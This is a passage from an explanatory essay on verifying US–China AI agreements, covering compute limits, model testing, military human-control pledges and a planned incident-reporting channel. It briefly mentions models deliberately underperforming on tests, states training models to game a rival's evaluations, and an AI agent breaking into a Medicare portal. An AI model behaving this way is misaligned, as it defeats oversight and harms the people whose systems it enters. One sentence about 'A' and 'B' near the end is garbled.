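Verification at data centres depends on two expensive projects. States would have to build and install special verification hardware, and set up a data centre that both sides have checked, where computers could analyse sensitive records without revealing them. Harack and colleagues estimate that this would take a few years. Scher and Thiergart also expect most of the methods they examine to need years of development, but think inspectors with enough physical access could often do without the missing technology.

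### A verified limit on computing is not a safety test

Even if all six layers worked, the rival's systems might still be unsafe. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state could prove it had kept to a technical rule without anyone knowing whether the rule reduced the danger. Suppose two states limit each training run to 10^26 calculations, and developers' methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a run at the limit achieves what would have taken 9 × 10^26 calculations at the start. Each state could verify that the other had complied while both states' models became much more dangerous.

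Compliance with the limit also doesn't show how often a model misbehaves. A small model with poor safeguards may delete more files than a large one with good safeguards. A state also needs tests or performance data to check a safety claim about a rival's system.

Scher and Thiergart divide the testing problem into three parts: the inspecting state has to test the right model, both sides have to keep their secrets, and the tests have to work. Secure enclaves could help with the first two, although today's chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The third is harder, and even a perfect enclave would not stop a model from deliberately underperforming and getting a misleadingly low score. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, so many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if states solve the first two problems.

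Performance data from actual use could fill part of the gap, but the inspecting state would need to know about every running copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. An enclave there could count failures without showing anyone the conversations. The inspected state might still refuse, especially if its own ministries or intelligence agencies used the model.

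Any government can download and test a rival's published models without the rival's cooperation, as CAISI and AISI have done. Verification arrangements therefore matter most for models that a state keeps private, but the state is also least likely to cooperate on those.

### Why armies won't share their test results

Military systems are an extreme case. Suppose a drone's software mistakes civilian trucks for tanks 1% of the time in clear weather and 20% of the time in snow. A rival that took part in testing it would learn about a danger to civilians, but also to move its tanks when it snows. Knowing a bomb's yield was much less useful to a rival, since learning that a warhead produced 120 kilotons didn't help anyone defend against it.

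Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less secure. They also expect technical problems with verifying mobile weapons. A state could show inspectors one version of a drone's software and load another after they left. A data centre can have permanent monitoring equipment, but few armies would accept a rival's sensor inside a weapon they might use against that rival.

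Researchers have proposed confidence-building measures, which aim to prevent misunderstandings without requiring either side to reveal how well its weapons work. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe several in *AI and International Stability* (2021). States could discuss how they test military AI without exchanging the results, promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet.

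The last idea is modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after several dangerous encounters between their navies. It required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations and not to simulate attacks on its ships. Each navy could see for itself whether the other complied. Similarly, if a rule required an uncrewed vessel to stay a certain distance from other ships, the other side could check compliance by radar without looking at the software.

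It is harder to observe whether states keep promises about human control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reached a broader understanding, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

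The two sides' accounts differ. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and that of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments would also have to decide which actions are "major" and how much human involvement is enough.

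A state under attack cannot tell from a missile whether an officer approved its launch. Even a complete log of approvals might prove little, because an officer who approves 100 targets an hour spends an average of 36 seconds on each, which may be too short to notice the software's mistakes. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. For now, the understanding is a statement of intent, and neither side can check whether the other is following it.

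### The US–China incident channel

The two governments have made more formal progress on accidents. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day.

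ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the American and Chinese statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the term President Trump prefers, and the Chinese one calls it AI.

Neither statement defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash, and who will answer at each end. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down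 a hospital.

A low threshold for sending warnings could produce far more of them than a high one. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, but few, if any, were comparable to closing a hospital. Important warnings might be lost among minor ones if the threshold is low, but a high threshold might leave the channel unused for years and its staff out of practice.

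A warning also has to convince the state that receives it. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

The timing of the message could help. Suppose China initially believes that one in five intrusions by American agents is deliberate. Suppose also that the United States would report half of all accidents before China noticed them, but only 5% of deliberate attacks, since an attacker usually wants to stay hidden. If a warning arrives before China has noticed anything, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to:

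(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 2.4%

If the United States explains an incident only after China complains, the explanation is much weaker evidence, because an attacker would also claim that it was an accident. If the United States would make that claim after 90% of attacks and 95% of real accidents, the claim lowers the probability that the incident was an attack only from 20% to 19%. China would then need evidence it could check, such as the agent's instructions and a record of the agent's actions to compare with China's own server logs. Forging a record that matches another country's logs in detail is difficult, but a deliberate attacker would already have a real record and would need to fake only the instructions.

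Governments can't send early warnings about incidents they haven't heard of. OpenAI, for instance, took weeks to detect its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, and weeks more to report it. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably hire technical staff to do it. He also thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

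Chinese officials seem to have similar details in mind. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, says the next talks should settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report. It also calls for the two sides to agree on what counts as a serious risk or a severe loss of control. A found much the same details missing when B told it there had been no "serious incident".

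The dialogue may also cover testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Sharing methods is easier than sharing results, because each state can try the other's tests on its own models in private. Shared methods would also give them a common way to measure, which they need before they can calibrate anything. But a state that learns how its rival tests models could train its own models to pass those tests.

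Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date of the next round of talks as 27 November and reports that the two sides were preparing for it through their existing trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the September round.
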